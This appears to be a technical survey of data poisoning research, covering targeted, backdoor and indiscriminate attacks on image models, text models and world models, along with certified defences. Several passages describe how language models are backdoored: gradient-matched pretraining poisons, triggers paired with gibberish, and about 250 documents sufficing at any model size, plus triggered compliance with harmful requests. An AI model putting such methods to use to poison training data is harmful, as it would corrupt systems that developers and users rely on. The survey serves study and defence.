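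*Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2023) attributes this weakness to the many minima of the inner problem, since a poison tuned to one may fail at another. Ideally, the attacker would optimise against the network on which the attack works least well, among those that fit the poisoned data. He and colleagues approximate this by moving the surrogate's weights a short distance in the direction that most harms the attack, then matching gradients there. They report stronger targeted, backdoor and indiscriminate attacks with little extra computation. However, the worst nearby network only roughly approximates one trained from a different random start, whose weights may be far from the surrogate's.

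A poison made for one exact image is also of limited use against a real object, which looks different from one photograph to the next. *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects* (2024) addresses the harder problem of targeting an object under varying conditions.

### Finding the poisons

Geiping and colleagues found that removing outliers was little better than removing images at random. In one test, 2,000 of the 5,000 images in a class were poisoned. Discarding the 500 most suspicious images removed 248 poisoned ones, while a random choice would have removed about 200. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any one example, weakened the attack. But lowering the attack's success rate below 15% reduced the model's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

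*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) presents a statistical test that detects the same kind of poison on CIFAR-10. The test missed fewer effective poisons than its theoretical bound allowed, and it left enough clean data for training. Researchers still use these attacks to evaluate new defences. *SAGE* (2026) proposes a way to clean poisoned data using verified examples. Its evaluation follows Schwarzschild and colleagues' protocol and includes both Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching.

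### Concealed poisons in text

Text is harder to optimise than images because an attacker can't change a word by a small amount. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (Wallace, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) adapted the unrolling approach to text. The attacker wants the model to misjudge any sentence that contains a chosen phrase, such as a film's title. The poisons must not contain any part of the phrase, so a victim who notices the problem can't find the poisons by searching for the phrase.

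The attacker unrolls one training step and averages the resulting gradient over several surrogate models with different random seeds and amounts of training. This gradient gives a first estimate of how much each replacement for a word would lower the attacker's loss. The attacker tries the 50 most promising replacements, keeps the best, and repeats this until none of the phrase's original words remain.

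A model that judged whether film reviews were positive was trained on about 67,000 examples, including 50 poisons. It misclassified 49% of the negative test sentences that contained the film's title, while its ordinary accuracy fell only from 94.8% to 94.7%. When Wallace and colleagues skipped the optimisation and inserted 50 mislabelled sentences that openly contained the title, the success rate was 100%. In translation, the open version reached 100% with just over 30 examples, while a partly concealed version reached a little over 40% with 150. In a language model that wrote replies to online comments, 150 concealed poisons made nearly 20% of its statements about one product negative.

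So in text the optimisation weakened the attack but partly concealed it. Many of the poisons were not fluent English, and ranking examples by how improbable they were under a language model uncovered 18 of the 50 within the first 622. A second method, which used the model's internal features, found 42, but this required inspecting 1,555 of 6,970 examples. That method also requires the defender to know the phrase.

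### Teaching a language model something absent from its data

Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, applied gradient matching to pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns from a huge body of text. They present it mainly as a way for the owner of a data set to detect whether a model was trained on that data. The owner makes up a secret prompt and response from random tokens (words or pieces of words) and never publishes either. The owner then adds texts to the data set whose training gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of the secret pair. Because text is discrete, the optimiser works with weighted mixtures of tokens and draws actual tokens from them at the end.

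To test a suspected model, the owner enters the secret prompt and checks whether the tokens of the response are among the model's top 20 predictions. A random token has a 0.04% chance of being in the top 20 out of about 49,000. With less than 0.005% of the training tokens poisoned, a model with 1.4 billion parameters had so many tokens of the secret responses in its top 20 that the probability of a coincidence was below $10^{-55}$. Passing this test is easier than making the model write the response, because a token can be in the top 20 without being the one the model outputs.

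The poisons transferred between models of different sizes, and those made with larger models worked better on the smallest one. The attacker must know the victim's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and must first train a language model. Inserting the secret pair directly worked best of the methods Bouaziz and colleagues compared. An ordinary filter for text quality rejected every one of their optimised texts.

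### 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, used no optimisation. They pretrained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document pairs a trigger with gibberish, so that a successfully poisoned model writes gibberish whenever its input contains the trigger.

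The attack worked on models of every size with 250 documents but failed with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned existing models to obey harmful requests that contain a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attacker needed. These results add to Schwarzschild and colleagues' case against the usual practice of measuring an attacker's budget as a share of the data.

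The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens. Bouaziz and colleagues limited their poison to 0.005% of the training data, or about 500,000 tokens for their largest model, which trained on 10 billion. Although the amounts of poison are similar, the unoptimised poison made models produce the behaviour outright, while the optimised poison left a statistical trace. The goals are too different for a direct comparison, but the difference in results is consistent with experiments by Wallace and colleagues and by Bouaziz and colleagues, in which writing the desired behaviour directly into the data worked better than optimising a disguise for it.

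Optimisation therefore seems worth the effort when the attacker can't simply demonstrate the behaviour in the training data. The image attacks are the clearest case, because the labels have to look right and the attacker can't put a trigger on the target. A backdoor attacker who controls the input after training has much less need to predict what training will do. Optimisation may still help when the attacker has fewer poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues didn't try to optimise the 100 documents that failed, so their result doesn't show that 250 is the minimum.

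The behaviours in the study were also simple, and more complicated ones might take more examples. In a separate experiment that made models switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the safety training that models normally get before release.

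## Lowering the overall accuracy of deep networks, 2021 to 2026

A targeted attack only has to change one prediction. To lower a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by ten percentage points, an attacker has to change about a thousand of the 10,000 test predictions with a single set of poisons. Gradient matching, which makes the gradient of ordinary training match the attacker's gradient, used 500 poisons for one target. If each target needed its own 500, a thousand targets would take 500,000 poisons, ten times the number of training images in CIFAR-10. So the same poisons have to cause errors on many test images. This is hard because most test images resemble many clean, correctly labelled training images.

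Some images are also much harder to poison than others. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, argue that averaging success rates over random targets hides the hardest cases. They add that targeted attacks leave no trace across the distribution as a whole. An attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy has to affect more than a few easy images, and any routine accuracy test may reveal the damage.

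Simple mislabelling hardly lowers the accuracy of deep networks. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu added mislabelled digits equal to 3% of MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training images. Accuracy fell by 1.52 percentage points for logistic regression, but by only 0.05 for a three-layer network and 0.01 for a convolutional network.

### Altering every training example

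The problem is much easier if the attacker can change the whole training set. The "attacker" may then be the data's owner, who wants to publish photographs without letting others train on them. The owner adds a small change $\sigma_i$ to every image $x_i$ and keeps its label:

$$\max_{\sigma} \; \mathcal{L}(D_{\text{val}}, w^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^* \in \arg\min_w \sum_i \ell(x_i + \sigma_i, y_i, w), \quad \lVert \sigma_i \rVert \le r.$$

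Unlike the general poisoning problem, this one has no clean data in its training loss. Researchers call the altered images unlearnable examples and usually make them by solving an easier problem.

Hanxun Huang and colleagues proposed error-minimising noise in 2021. As Lu and colleagues set it out, both levels minimise the same loss:

$$\min_w \min_\sigma \sum_i \ell(x_i + \sigma_i, y_i, w).$$

The network and the noise are therefore both optimised to lower the training loss. Making the data easier to fit protects it because the noise gives the network a shortcut. Suppose that an image's real content predicts its label 90% of the time and the noise predicts it every time. A network that minimises its training loss will rely on the noise, so it will classify clean images poorly because they don't contain it.

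Also in 2021, Liam Fowl and colleagues removed the inner problem. They fixed the weights $w$ of a trained network and chose the changes that maximised its loss. The results are ordinary adversarial examples, which the fixed network misclassifies, but they keep their original labels. They probably work as poisons because an altered image of a cat has features that networks normally use to recognise, say, dogs. A new network trained on that image learns to associate those features with cats.

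Both methods depend on reaching nearly all the data. Lu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different shares of error-minimising images. Its accuracy was 95.0% with none, 94.4% with 20%, 91.9% with 60% and 86.9% with 80%, then fell to 19.9% when every image carried the noise. Adding such images equal to 3% of the clean data lowered accuracy by only 0.19 points. The shortcut makes the altered images useless for learning without causing the network to learn anything false about clean ones. Critics have said the approach gives people "a false sense of security".

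### A network that generates the poisons

Lu and colleagues found that, with a small share of poison, they had to solve something closer to the full bilevel problem. They also had to solve it on full data sets, whereas many earlier attacks used small subsets. For two of those earlier attacks, they found that a fixed 3% share of poison did less damage as the training set grew.

Their attacker doesn't optimise the poisoned images directly. A second network with parameters $\theta$, the generator, takes real training images and their labels and produces altered images $D'$ with the same labels. With $A$ for the victim's validation loss, the attacker changes $\theta$ along the total gradient

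$$\frac{dA}{d\theta} = -\left(\frac{\partial D'}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \bigl(\nabla^2_{wD'}\mathcal{L}\bigr)^{\!\top} H^{-1}\, \frac{\partial A}{\partial w}.$$

This is the implicit hypergradient with one more factor for the generator and no direct term. The attacker computes it with conjugate gradients at the victim model's current weights, instead of waiting for training to converge. The full procedure, called total gradient descent ascent (TGDA), goes as follows:

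1. Train the generator to reproduce its input, and train a copy of the victim's model on clean data.
2. Move the generator one step up the total gradient.
3. Train the model for 20 steps on the clean data and the current poisons.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 200 passes, then generate the final poisons.

Lu and colleagues measure the damage by training a new model from scratch on the clean and poisoned data together. The attack takes no longer with a larger poisoning budget because the attacker optimises a generator.

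With poison equal to 3% of the clean data, TGDA lowered accuracy on MNIST by 2.79 points for logistic regression, 1.50 for the three-layer network and 1.11 for the convolutional one. Back-gradient optimisation, the 2017 attack that unrolls training, lowered it by 2.53, 0.37 and 0.09 points on the same models. It took 2,153 hours on the convolutional network, compared with 75 for TGDA. On CIFAR-10, TGDA lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy by 5.54 points in 162 hours. MetaPoison, which unrolls two steps and was designed for single targets, lowered it by 2.05 points in 108 hours.

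The attack depended on anticipating the learner's response. When the attacker skipped step 3, which retrains the model, the accuracy drops on MNIST shrank to 0.05 points for logistic regression and 0.02 for the three-layer network. Giving the attacker and the learner the same loss had worked well against linear models, but here it left the three-layer network about as accurate as before and made the convolutional network slightly more accurate. Skipping the generator's pretraining also weakened the attack, reducing the drop on the three-layer network to 0.57 points.

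TGDA relies on warm starts, but these don't seem to inflate its results. A version that kept returning to the clean weights did less damage to a newly trained victim, lowering the convolutional network's accuracy by 0.80 points instead of 1.11.

Poisons made for the convolutional network lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 3.22 points, while those made for logistic regression lowered the convolutional network's by only 0.27. Poisons made for logistic regression lowered that model's own accuracy by 2.79 points, less than the transferred poisons did, so the attack cannot have found the best poison even for the simplest model. The results are also an exception to the earlier finding that poisons made on simpler surrogate models often transfer better.

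### Which models an attacker can reach

Accuracy drops of one to five points could mean that the attacks were weak or that stronger ones were impossible. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) address this question in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* by first picking a bad model and then asking whether any poisoned data could make training produce it.

Let $\varepsilon$ be the amount of poison as a fraction of the clean data. Let $g_c(w)$ and $g_p(w)$ be the average training gradients on the clean data and on the poison. Training can settle at $w$ only if

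$$g_c(w) + \varepsilon\, g_p(w) = 0.$$

Lu and colleagues call $w$ reachable if some permitted poison satisfies this equation. In least-squares regression, a single distant point can have an arbitrarily large gradient, so any target is reachable with any positive share of poison. In the three-number example, one poison point at $p = 4w - 6$ moves the fit to any $w$ the attacker chooses.

Classifiers are different because their losses limit how hard one point can pull. In logistic regression with two classes, take the dot product of the equation with $w$. A poison $x$ with label $y$, which is $1$ or $-1$, contributes

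$$w \cdot g = \frac{-t}{1+e^{t}}, \qquad t = y\, w \cdot x.$$

This never falls below about $-0.278$. A point that the target model classifies correctly by a wide margin has almost no gradient, and a point near the boundary has a small $t$. If $w \cdot g_c(w)$ is positive, the poison can cancel it only when

$$\varepsilon \ge \tau = \frac{w \cdot g_c(w)}{0.278} \approx 3.6\; w \cdot g_c(w).$$

The quantity $w \cdot g_c(w)$ is the rate at which the clean loss rises as all the weights grow in proportion, so reaching a model that is confidently wrong takes a lot of poisoned data. If the attacker can use any inputs, this share is also enough. If $w \cdot g_c(w)$ is negative, any positive share is enough.

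One of their examples has three clean points on a line, with positives at $-1$ and $1$ and a negative at $0$. Logistic regression can't separate them and gives every point odds of 2 to 1 in favour of positive. If the attacker wants odds of 4 to 1 everywhere, the formula gives $\tau \approx 0.67$, or two poisons for three clean points. Adding two positives at $0$ produces those odds, since the data then contain four positives and one negative. A single poison can't produce them, however far away the attacker puts it.

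For neural networks, Lu and colleagues apply the condition only to the last layer, which makes it necessary but not sufficient. They use the two-class formula even for data with ten or more classes because it predicts their results better. The threshold they can prove for ten classes is about four times lower, so the two-class threshold is a useful estimate rather than a limit. Training may also settle at a different point where the gradient is zero.

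### Cancelling the gradient

Lu and colleagues find bad target weights by directly changing a trained model's weights, with a limit on how far they may move. The attacker then adjusts the poisoned inputs to minimise $\tfrac12\lVert g_c(w) + \varepsilon g_p(w)\rVert^2$ at the target $w$. This method, called gradient cancelling, generalises the KKT attack on linear models and needs neither a Hessian inverse nor repeated training.

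The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the victims lost with 3% poison. In the last column, the attacker had to keep pixel values within the range of the clean images.

| Victim | Clean accuracy | TGDA | Gradient cancelling | Cancelling, limited range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.4% | 2.8 | 23.0 | 11.3 |
| Three-layer network, MNIST | 98.0% | 1.5 | 6.1 | 3.3 |
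| Convolutional network, MNIST | 99.1% | 1.1 | 9.6 | 5.9 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.0% | 5.5 | 13.7 | – |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 66.7% | 4.4 | 13.2 | – |

Much of the earlier attacks' weakness therefore came from poor optimisation. But limiting the range of the inputs roughly halved the attack's damage on MNIST, which suggests that the unrestricted results rely partly on inputs that aren't valid images. The SEVER defence reduced the unrestricted attack's damage on MNIST by a little over 40%.

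An attacker can benefit from aiming for target weights that it can't reach. For logistic regression, the target weights would have lowered accuracy by 70.9 points, and the estimated threshold for reaching them was poison equal to 115% of the clean data. An attacker with 3% still got almost a third of that drop, and one with 10% lowered accuracy by 63.8 points. The threshold applies only to reaching those exact weights, so it doesn't limit the damage an attacker can do with less poison.

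The results also depend strongly on the choice of target. Halving all the weights of the logistic regression target leaves its decisions unchanged but makes it less confident. Doing so lowered the threshold from 115% to 54% and raised the damage done by 3% poison from 23.0 to 44.1 points. An attacker who fixes the target first may therefore miss an equally inaccurate model that is much easier to reach.

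### Differentiating through a whole training run

In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) return to unrolling, this time through a complete training run and without approximating the gradient. To save memory, they store a few checkpoints, as Domke had suggested, and run training forwards again from the nearest one, whereas Maclaurin and colleagues ran training backwards.

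With 1,000 training steps, the first run can save the state at steps 0, 100, 200 and so on, up to 900. The attacker reruns the last hundred steps from step 900 and saves every tenth state, then reruns the last ten and saves them all. After differentiating through those ten steps, the attacker deletes their states and moves on to the ten before them. In general, splitting each stretch into $k$ parts requires memory for about $k\log_k T$ states and $1 + \log_k T$ runs of training. For $T = 1{,}000$ and $k = 10$, that is about 30 states and four runs. Every rerun must use the same randomness, such as the order of the data. The backward pass is extra work, since the attacker must differentiate through steps that themselves contain gradients.

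Engstrom and colleagues often got infinite values when they computed exact hypergradients for ordinary training routines. Even a finite hypergradient describes only the effect of a tiny change to the data, so following it for a normal step may not help if it changes abruptly nearby. Engstrom and colleagues therefore modified the training routine so that the trained model responds more smoothly to changes in the data.

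To measure smoothness, they train three models: one on the original data, one with a small random change to the data and one with twice that change. For each weight, they check whether the first and second halves of the change moved it in the same direction. Suppose one weight goes from 0.10 to 0.12 to 0.14 and another from 0.10 to 0.12 to 0.09. The first kept its direction and counts as $+1$, while the second reversed and counts as $-1$. Averaging these values in proportion to how far each weight moved overall, 0.04 and 0.01, gives a score of 0.6 out of a maximum of 1.

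Networks scored better when they were wider, normalised their values before each nonlinearity instead of after it, or had scaled-down final outputs. For poisoning, Engstrom and colleagues also replaced max pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values, with averaging. The smoothest routines were nearly as accurate as the best ones, and their hypergradients were much more useful for raising the validation loss.

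The attacker can replace 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images, or 2.5%. The poisoned images start as real ones. In each round, the attacker trains a new network from a new random start with the data in a new order, so the attacker can't tune the poisons to one particular run. The attacker then computes the hypergradient of the network's loss on some validation images and moves every poisoned pixel and label a small step in the direction of the hypergradient's sign, keeping pixels within the valid range.

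The attack lowered test accuracy from 92% to 78%, below the 83% that a single-layer network reaches when trained on the clean data. In the same setting, gradient cancelling lowered accuracy by less than one point, far less than in the 2023 paper. Engstrom and colleagues attribute the difference to their requirement that poisons be valid images. This is probably not the whole reason, since on MNIST the limited range removed only about half the damage. The two papers also used different networks and training routines.

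Their attacker could set the labels to any mixture of classes, whereas Lu and colleagues left the labels unchanged in both of their attacks. A victim who checks labels might notice poisons with mixed labels.

A real attacker also cannot make the victim train smoothly, so Engstrom and colleagues tested the finished poisons on a standard version of the network. Most of the damage transferred, and poisoning 2.5% of the training data lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points, from 92.8% to 82.6%. For a single target, simulating two training steps on many networks had been enough. These results suggest that an attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy gains much more from simulating all of training.

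### Cheaper curvature

In *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients*, Liao, Dangel and Yu (2026) try to reduce the computation the implicit formula requires. They replace the slowest part of TGDA, the repeated Hessian-vector products needed to solve $Hv = \partial A/\partial w$.

Their replacement, Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (KFAC), treats each layer of the network separately. For a layer, let $a$ be its input and $g$ the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. KFAC averages $aa^\top$ over the data to get a matrix $M_a$, and $gg^\top$ to get $M_g$. It then approximates the layer's curvature by the Kronecker product $M_g \otimes M_a$, which contains every product of an entry of one matrix with an entry of the other. If $V$ holds the layer's part of $\partial A/\partial w$ in the shape of its weight matrix, the approximate solution is

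$$M_g^{-1}\, V\, M_a^{-1}.$$

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its exact curvature matrix has a trillion entries. KFAC instead stores two matrices with a million entries each. To do this, it ignores interactions between layers and assumes that a layer's inputs and gradients vary independently. The attacker damps both matrices so that they can be inverted.

With 3% poison, switching TGDA to KFAC made the attack faster and stronger. On MNIST, the accuracy drop rose from 2.78 to 5.40 points for logistic regression and from 1.48 to 3.99 points for a small neural network. The attack on the network took 3.2 hours instead of 7.3. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the drop rose from 2.04 to 3.44 points and the time fell from 21.5 hours to 6.2.

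The CIFAR-10 result is less impressive than it looks, because TGDA had lowered a convolutional network's accuracy by 4.29 points in the 2022 paper. Liao and colleagues started from a less accurate network and left gradient cancelling out of the comparison. On MNIST, gradient cancelling with limited pixel values had lowered the accuracy of logistic regression about twice as much, though it lowered that of a three-layer network slightly less.

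For unlearnable examples, a simpler method, error-minimising noise, still lowered accuracy the most. Liao and colleagues used a small convolutional network to compute changes to CIFAR-10 and tested them on a ResNet-18, which reached 92.4% accuracy on clean data. The KFAC version lowered this to 42.3% in 3.8 hours, compared with 78.2% in 11.5 hours for a version with conjugate gradients. Error-minimising noise lowered it to 32.7% in under half an hour. When the attacker can change the whole training set, a better hypergradient doesn't seem to be worth the extra computation.

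### Poisoning a world model

Overall damage can also mean worse decisions. A world model is a network that predicts the next state of an environment from the current state and an action. A robot can use it to plan by simulating several sequences of actions and choosing the one with the highest predicted reward. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) presents an attack on such a model while its developer fine-tunes it on new experience. The attacker can change some of the recorded next states, but not the states, actions or rewards that go with them.

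The full problem has a third level, because the data determine the world model and the world model determines the plans. Hu and colleagues split it in two. They first look for a harmful world model with parameters $\psi$:

$$\min_\psi \; J\bigl(\pi^*(\psi)\bigr) + \lambda\, \Delta(\psi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi^*(\psi) \in \arg\max_\pi J_\psi(\pi).$$

Here $J_\psi(\pi)$ is the total reward that the world model predicts for a policy $\pi$, and $J$ is the reward in the real environment. The penalty $\Delta$ keeps the model's predictions close to reality. Once the attack has a target model, it uses gradient matching to choose false next states that pull fine-tuning towards that model.

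Differentiating the planner's response $\pi^*(\psi)$ would take too much computation, so Hu and colleagues adapt a first-order method called BOME. It treats the policy as a free variable and requires its predicted reward to be at least as high as that of a policy the attacker gets from several ordinary improvement steps. In the three-number example, the corresponding constraint requires the gap between the training loss at $w$ and the lowest possible loss, which is $4(w-w^*)^2$, to be zero. The attacker can reduce this gap using only first derivatives of the loss, without computing $dw^*/dp$.

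In Liao and colleagues' experiments on the convolutional network, BOME did about as much damage as the original TGDA but took 5.9 hours instead of 21.5. It was about as fast as the KFAC version but did less damage.

In the main experiments, the victim trained on a million clean transitions (a state, an action and the next state) and then fine-tuned on 5,000 more, 10% of which the attacker had altered. Average reward fell on all 12 simulated control tasks, by between 4% and 25%. The largest drop, from 637 to 478, was on the task of making a simulated dog run. On most tasks, the altered data was about as close to a clean model's predictions as real data was. Hu and colleagues report results for a version of TRIM on only one task, where it made the attack stronger, as it had with stealthy attacks on regression.

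The bilevel search for a target didn't always help. Hu and colleagues tested a version of the attack that replaced the target with a random perturbation, and it did more harm than the full attack on two of the 12 tasks. On one of them, pushing an object, the random version reduced the reward from 1,784 to 1,476, while the full attack reduced it to 1,641. The published settings favour stealth, and the full attack's advantage was generally larger when the attacker accepted more visible changes.

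Overwriting the world model with the harmful target lowered the dog's reward to 270, much further than the poison did. Hu and colleagues choose the target without considering how easily data can produce it, much as the 2023 attack fixed its target weights in advance. They suggest optimising the target and the poisoned data together.

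## Proving how much damage poisoning can do, 2020 to 2026

A poisoning attack may fail because the model is robust or because the attacker missed a better poison. With the same budget, gradient cancelling did about a hundred times as much damage to a convolutional network as the older back-gradient attack, so the older attack's result gave almost no indication of how much damage was possible.

Suppose an attacker has found the poison $D'_0$ and someone else has proved that no permitted poison can do more damage than $B$. Then

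$$A(D'_0, w^*) \;\le\; \max_{D' \in \Phi} A(D', w^*) \;\le\; B.$$

Better attacks raise the left side, and better proofs, called certificates, lower the right side. The 2017 certificate by Steinhardt and colleagues bounded the average loss and assumed that the test data resembled the training data. Most later certificates show that no poison within the budget can change the model's prediction for a given test input. Researchers report the certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which they have such a proof.

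### Voting among separately trained models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gets a certificate without analysing training. The defender splits the training set into $k$ parts, trains a separate model on each and has the models vote. A hash function computes a number from each example's own content, and that number determines the example's part. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values. No example affects where another one goes, so adding or removing one example changes one part and therefore at most one vote.

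Suppose that 49 models vote on whether a picture shows a dog or a fish, and dog wins by 32 to 17. Each poisoned example can turn at most one dog vote into a fish vote, which narrows the lead by two. Dog therefore still wins by at least 25 to 24 after seven poisoned examples, but an eighth could make fish win. In general, the certificate is half the lead, rounded down, with a small correction for ties. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because the new version may land in a different part from the old one, so the same vote guarantees the outcome against only three altered examples.

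This works for any learner that always produces the same model from the same data, which Levine and Feizi ensure by sorting the examples and fixing the random seeds. The proof doesn't require solving the inner problem because it assumes the worst case, in which a single poisoned example gives the attacker complete control over a model.

The certificate cannot exceed $k/2$, so the defender wants many parts, but more parts mean fewer examples for each model. The table shows this tradeoff on CIFAR-10. The "tolerated" columns give the number of changes at which certified accuracy is still 50%.

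| Parts | Clean accuracy, any poison | Insertions or deletions tolerated | Clean accuracy, label flips only | Flips tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70.2% | 9 | 90.9% | 25 |
| 250 | 55.7% | 5 | 90.3% | 124 |
| 1,000 | 44.5% | – | 89.0% | 392 |

A ResNet-18 trained on all of CIFAR-10 reaches about 95% accuracy, so a guarantee against nine changes among 50,000 training images lowers accuracy by roughly 25 percentage points, although part of that drop is due to a simpler network. Handwritten digits are easier to learn from a few examples, and with MNIST split into 1,200 parts, clean accuracy was still 95.9%. Half the test images were safe against 448 insertions or deletions of training images.

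Guarantees against label flips are much easier to obtain because the defender can trust the images. Every model can use features learned from the whole training set without labels, and only its last step depends on the few labels in its own part of that set.

These figures are calculated as if the attacker could choose a new poison for every test image, so accuracy under any single poison may be higher. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger doesn't fool the models whose training data contains no poison.

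*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the certificate by reusing each example in several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if a task takes at least $n$ clean examples to learn, a training set of $N$ examples can tolerate only on the order of $N/n$ poisoned ones. Partition voting achieves this up to a constant factor, since the defender can train $N/n$ models on $n$ examples each. If the conjecture is true, the main way to get much stronger guarantees is to find learners that need less data.

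### Following every parameter through training

Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, certify one ordinary model instead of a vote among several models. They keep a lower and an upper limit for every parameter that hold under any permitted poison. At each training step, they bound the gradients that such poison could produce with the parameters anywhere within their current limits, and update the limits accordingly. After training, they use the final limits to bound the model's outputs on a test input. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no permitted poison can change the prediction.

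The three-number learner shows how this goes wrong. Suppose it starts from $w = 2$ with a step size of 0.1 and the derivative $4w - 6 - p$. If $w$ lies between $L$ and $U$ and the poison $p$ between 0 and 10, the derivative lies between $4L - 16$ and $4U - 6$, so the new limits are

$$L' = L - 0.1\,(4U - 6), \qquad U' = U - 0.1\,(4L - 16).$$

After one step the limits are 1.8 and 2.8, exactly the range an attacker can reach. Over the next four steps the distance between the limits grows to 2.4, 4.4, 7.1 and 10.9, while the width of the true range grows only to 1.6, 2.0, 2.2 and 2.3 and never exceeds 2.5. The limits spread because the formula for $L'$ combines the lowest possible $w$ with a derivative that only the highest possible $w$ would have. Real training pulls high and low values of $w$ together, and the calculation does not account for this.

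The limits are even looser for models with many parameters, because the method picks the worst poisons separately for each parameter, whereas a real attacker has to choose one set for all of them. Wider and deeper networks also have looser limits. Sosnin and colleagues acknowledge that useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual. The budget applies to each batch, so the guarantee covers an attacker who poisons that many examples in every batch.

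Their image experiments retrain only part of a network. In one, they trained a classifier of retinal scans without the rarest disease class, then added that class and retrained the dense layer. Each batch contained 3,000 scans of the new class. With about 600 of them possibly mislabelled, the guaranteed accuracy fell to that of the original model, so the new data no longer had a guaranteed benefit.

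In a test with flipped labels on MNIST, the method never beat partition voting. It beat randomised smoothing, an older certificate based on randomly flipping training labels, only for small numbers of flips. Its advantage is that the defender needs only a single model, where partition voting used 3,000, and can keep the usual training procedure unless the attacker can add arbitrary examples. In that case, the defender has to cap the size of each example's gradient. Computing the limits typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) extends the framework to unlearning and differential privacy.

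### A very wide network as a support vector machine

Two papers from the Technical University of Munich address the bilevel problem directly. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who changes node features, and *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) considers one who flips labels. Both rely on the fact that training is simpler in very wide networks.

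When a layer has a huge number of neurons, each weight has to move only slightly for the network to fit its data. The output is then almost a linear function of the weights throughout training, and its behaviour depends on the neural tangent kernel,

$$Q_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla_w f_i \cdot \nabla_w f_j\bigr],$$

where $f_i$ is the output for node $i$ and the average is over random starting weights. $Q_{ij}$ measures how strongly a training step on node $j$ moves the output for node $i$. For common graph networks it has an explicit formula in terms of the features and edges.

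In the limit of infinite width, the kernel stays fixed during training. A network trained with the hinge loss and a penalty on its last layer then makes the same predictions as a support vector machine with kernel $Q$. This makes the inner problem convex. The support vector machine may have several optimal sets of weights $\alpha$, but the predictions are the same whichever set training finds.

### From KKT conditions to whole numbers

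The machine classifies a test node $t$ by the sign of $p_t = \sum_i y_i \alpha_i Q_{ti}$, where the sum is over the labelled nodes. Suppose the clean model predicts the positive class. The attacker then wants to make $p_t$ as low as possible, and if the lowest value any poison can achieve is still positive, the prediction is safe. To find that value, both papers replace training with its KKT conditions:

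$$\sum_j y_i y_j \alpha_j Q_{ij} - 1 = u_i - v_i, \qquad u_i\alpha_i = 0, \qquad v_i(C - \alpha_i) = 0,$$

with $0 \le \alpha_i \le C$ and $u_i, v_i \ge 0$.

These conditions describe the same reserve, margin and error points as the 2012 attack on support vector machines. A reserve point clears the margin by $u_i$, an error point falls short of it by $v_i$, and for a margin point both are zero. Two binary variables per labelled node record which kind of point it is. Biggio and colleagues took tiny steps to keep every point in its set, but here a solver searches over all possible assignments and can discard most of them in bulk.

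The solver handles mixed-integer linear programmes, in which the objective and constraints are linear and some variables must be whole numbers. The conditions still contain products of variables, and whether these products can be rewritten exactly in linear form depends on what the attacker changes.

If the attacker flips labels, the products have the form $z_i = y_i\alpha_i$, where $y_i$ is either $-1$ or 1. They are equivalent to the linear inequalities

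$$-\alpha_i \le z_i \le \alpha_i, \qquad \alpha_i - C(1-y_i) \le z_i \le C(1+y_i) - \alpha_i.$$

When $y_i = 1$, these inequalities leave only $z_i = \alpha_i$, and when $y_i = -1$, they leave only $z_i = -\alpha_i$. Similar inequalities handle the other products. None of these steps is an approximation, so the label certificate is exact for an infinitely wide network. The solver either proves that the prediction is safe or finds a set of label flips that changes it.

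If the attacker changes features, the kernel itself varies, and $\alpha_j Q_{ij}$ is a product of two continuous variables. Gosch and colleagues calculate a lower and an upper limit for each kernel entry, then let the solver choose any value for the product between $\alpha_j Q^L_{ij}$ and $\alpha_j Q^U_{ij}$. The feature certificate is therefore only a bound, because the solver may combine kernel entries that no single set of features could produce. A positive minimum still proves that the prediction is robust, but a negative one doesn't show whether a real attack could succeed. The certificate also covers backdoors, because the solver can let the test node's kernel entries vary.

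### Certified results on small graphs

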